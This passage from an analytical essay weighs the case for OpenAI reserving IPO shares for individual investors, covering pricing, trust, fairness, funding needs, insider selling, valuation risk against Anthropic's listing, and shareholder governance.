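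Strong demand may also help the seller more than the buyers. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argues that "individual money is less sensitive to price", so banks that rely on it can set a higher offer price than if they sold only to institutions. Dina quotes him on Anthropic, which priced its shares $5 above the top of its range.

So far the evidence for this is mixed. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold a lot of stock to individuals and still rose by almost a fifth on their first day, so their offer prices weren't too high for the market at the time, though SpaceX's buyers were slightly down by December. In the Finnish research, a broker's customers didn't bid more for its shares than other investors did. But they were choosing their own prices on the exchange, whereas individuals in an IPO mostly accept or refuse a price set by institutions and banks.

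If Rolfes is right, OpenAI should be most careful about using individuals' orders to justify its price when institutions are offering less.

### Whether shareholders would trust AI more

Friar's argument depends on share ownership producing trust. It might do so through loyalty, which most of Bumped's users reported. But those users got their stock for free, and someone who loses half their savings on OpenAI shares may well trust the company less.

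This may also be the wrong kind of trust. OpenAI shareholders have a financial reason to hope that its products succeed and that regulation doesn't slow it down. They may sound more favourable towards AI in a survey for that reason alone.

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a related worry in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, writing that the risks of the company's technology "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets", according to Dina. Once millions of people have savings in an AI company, a government that restricts the company also costs them money.

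A better argument for trust is that public companies have to publish audited accounts and can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. OpenAI would benefit from that discipline. In September it told investors that its annualized revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore. But OpenAI would face the same rules if it went public and sold every share to institutions, so this argument supports a listing without justifying a reserve of shares for individuals.

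### Who would share in the gains

The fairness argument is stronger. Companies now stay private for longer, so founders, staff and venture capital funds have often made most of the money by the time most people can buy shares. A retail allocation lets individuals buy at the same price as institutions.

Many individuals would soon own some OpenAI stock anyway, because index funds buy shares in large companies after they list, and many Americans hold these funds in 401(k) plans, their workplace retirement accounts. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic. An index fund also spreads risk over hundreds of companies and doesn't require investors to judge what OpenAI is worth.

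Index funds, by contrast, pay the market price. In Anthropic's IPO, a person with an allocation paid $83 a share, while a fund buying at the first day's close would have paid $97.17. That is a real advantage, but it comes to about $170 on a $1,000 purchase and depends on the shares rising.

Neither route would give individuals the gains that early investors have already made. Square was worth about $3 billion at its offer price, and the shares its merchants bought rose roughly tenfold over nine years. People who bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would do as well only if the company's value reached about $12.5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

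People with no savings to invest would get nothing from an allocation or an index fund, so Friar overstates what any IPO could do when she says "everyone". If the aim is for everyone to gain from AI, lower prices for ChatGPT or higher taxes on AI companies would reach far more people. That doesn't make an allocation unfair, since somebody will get the shares and some of those buyers might as well be individuals.

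### Paying for the computers

OpenAI needs money. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in a single quarter. According to Kitson, it has trouble getting affordable loans because it has no official credit rating. Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) reports that people involved in the autumn round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, but a company losing that much can hardly treat new funding as optional.

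A retail allocation doesn't necessarily raise more money, though. If institutions would have bought all $80 billion of shares at the same price, giving individuals 20% of them changes who owns the company but not how much it receives. The $16 billion from individuals would cover less than four months of OpenAI's losses at the recent rate.

Selling to individuals raises more money only if institutions want fewer shares than OpenAI hopes to sell, or won't pay as much for them. That may well be the case. Some investors cut their commitments in October as AI stocks fell, and OpenAI then planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

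But this is also when the winner's curse makes a retail allocation riskiest for the people who receive it, as Vonage's customers may have found. Individuals should therefore be more wary of buying when OpenAI needs their money more. OpenAI could reduce the risk to them by cancelling or shrinking the allocation if institutions don't want the shares at the final price, but it would then lose the extra money when it needed it.

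OpenAI could fairly reply that institutions are sometimes wrong. They would not pay $11 a share for Square, and its merchants who bought at $9 did well. But the merchants got that price because Square lowered it, and a company desperate for cash may be less willing to cut its price.

### Whether earlier investors would be cashing out

Critics of large retail allocations say they give earlier investors someone to sell to. How far this is true depends on which shares are on sale. The company receives the money from any new shares it issues and can spend it on computers, while existing shareholders keep the money from any shares they sell. Many technology IPOs include both kinds of shares, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it plans to offer.

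Anthropic's IPO shows why the split on the first day doesn't settle the matter. Its seven founders sold 23.65 million shares for almost $2 billion, only 2.4% of the original offering, and the rest of the money went to Anthropic. But according to Bercea, the lock-up terms also let other directors, officers and current and former staff sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. That is about twice as many as individuals bought in the IPO. A Robinhood customer with an allocation, though, would have had to wait 30 days to sell if the broker applied the rule it used for SpaceX.

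OpenAI's earlier investors would need buyers with or without a retail allocation, and most of those buyers would probably be institutions. Insiders who sell don't necessarily think the shares are overpriced. An engineer with nearly all her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of it. Some of those waiting to sell may be individual investors, because the bank clients who bought at a valuation of $852 billion in March would be in profit at $1.25 trillion.

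So the charge is too strong as a general objection, but it would have merit if OpenAI combined a large retail allocation with letting insiders sell early and penalizing individuals who sold. OpenAI could avoid this problem by making insiders wait at least as long to sell as its smallest investors.

### The risk of loss

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times the $50 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported to investors in September. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar commitments, which was less than 19 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would be worth about $930 billion, and $1,000 of shares bought at the $1.25 trillion valuation would be worth about $740.

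The comparison is rough, because the revenue figures are from different months and the companies may calculate them differently. Anthropic's ratio may also be too high or too low. But Anthropic has much smaller operating losses, so it is hard to see why OpenAI deserves the higher ratio.

OpenAI's answer is that it expects to grow quickly. According to Kitson, it forecasts that revenue will rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If that forecast is right, a $1.25 trillion valuation would be only 12 times 2027 revenue. But individuals who bought shares in an IPO in the first half of that year would be paying for this growth before most of it had happened, and relying on the forecast of a company that has recently had to correct its figures.

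None of this shows the shares would be a bad investment. OpenAI may lower the price before it lists, and someone who invests $500 they can afford to lose takes little risk. The risk is greater for first-time investors who treat an invitation from a product they use every day as a recommendation.

### How much say small shareholders would have

If individuals bought $16 billion of shares in a company worth $1.25 trillion, they would own about 1.3% of it. Even if every share carried one vote and all of these individuals voted, they would have little influence over shareholder votes.

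OpenAI's structure may leave them with less influence than that. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. If the foundation keeps this power after the IPO, public shareholders won't be able to replace the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, as more important than OpenAI's foundation. But OpenAI's for-profit company has also been a public benefit corporation since the restructuring.

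Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects most of the board.

This further weakens the argument about trust, because people might reasonably trust a company more if they could help hold it to account. Small shareholders rarely can, but at Tesla they at least had enough votes that the board spent money seeking their support.

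Some investors may prefer a board that doesn't answer to shareholders, because it is freer to hold back a product it thinks is unsafe. But shareholders would bear part of the cost of holding a product back, so OpenAI should say so in any invitation to its users, not only in the prospectus.
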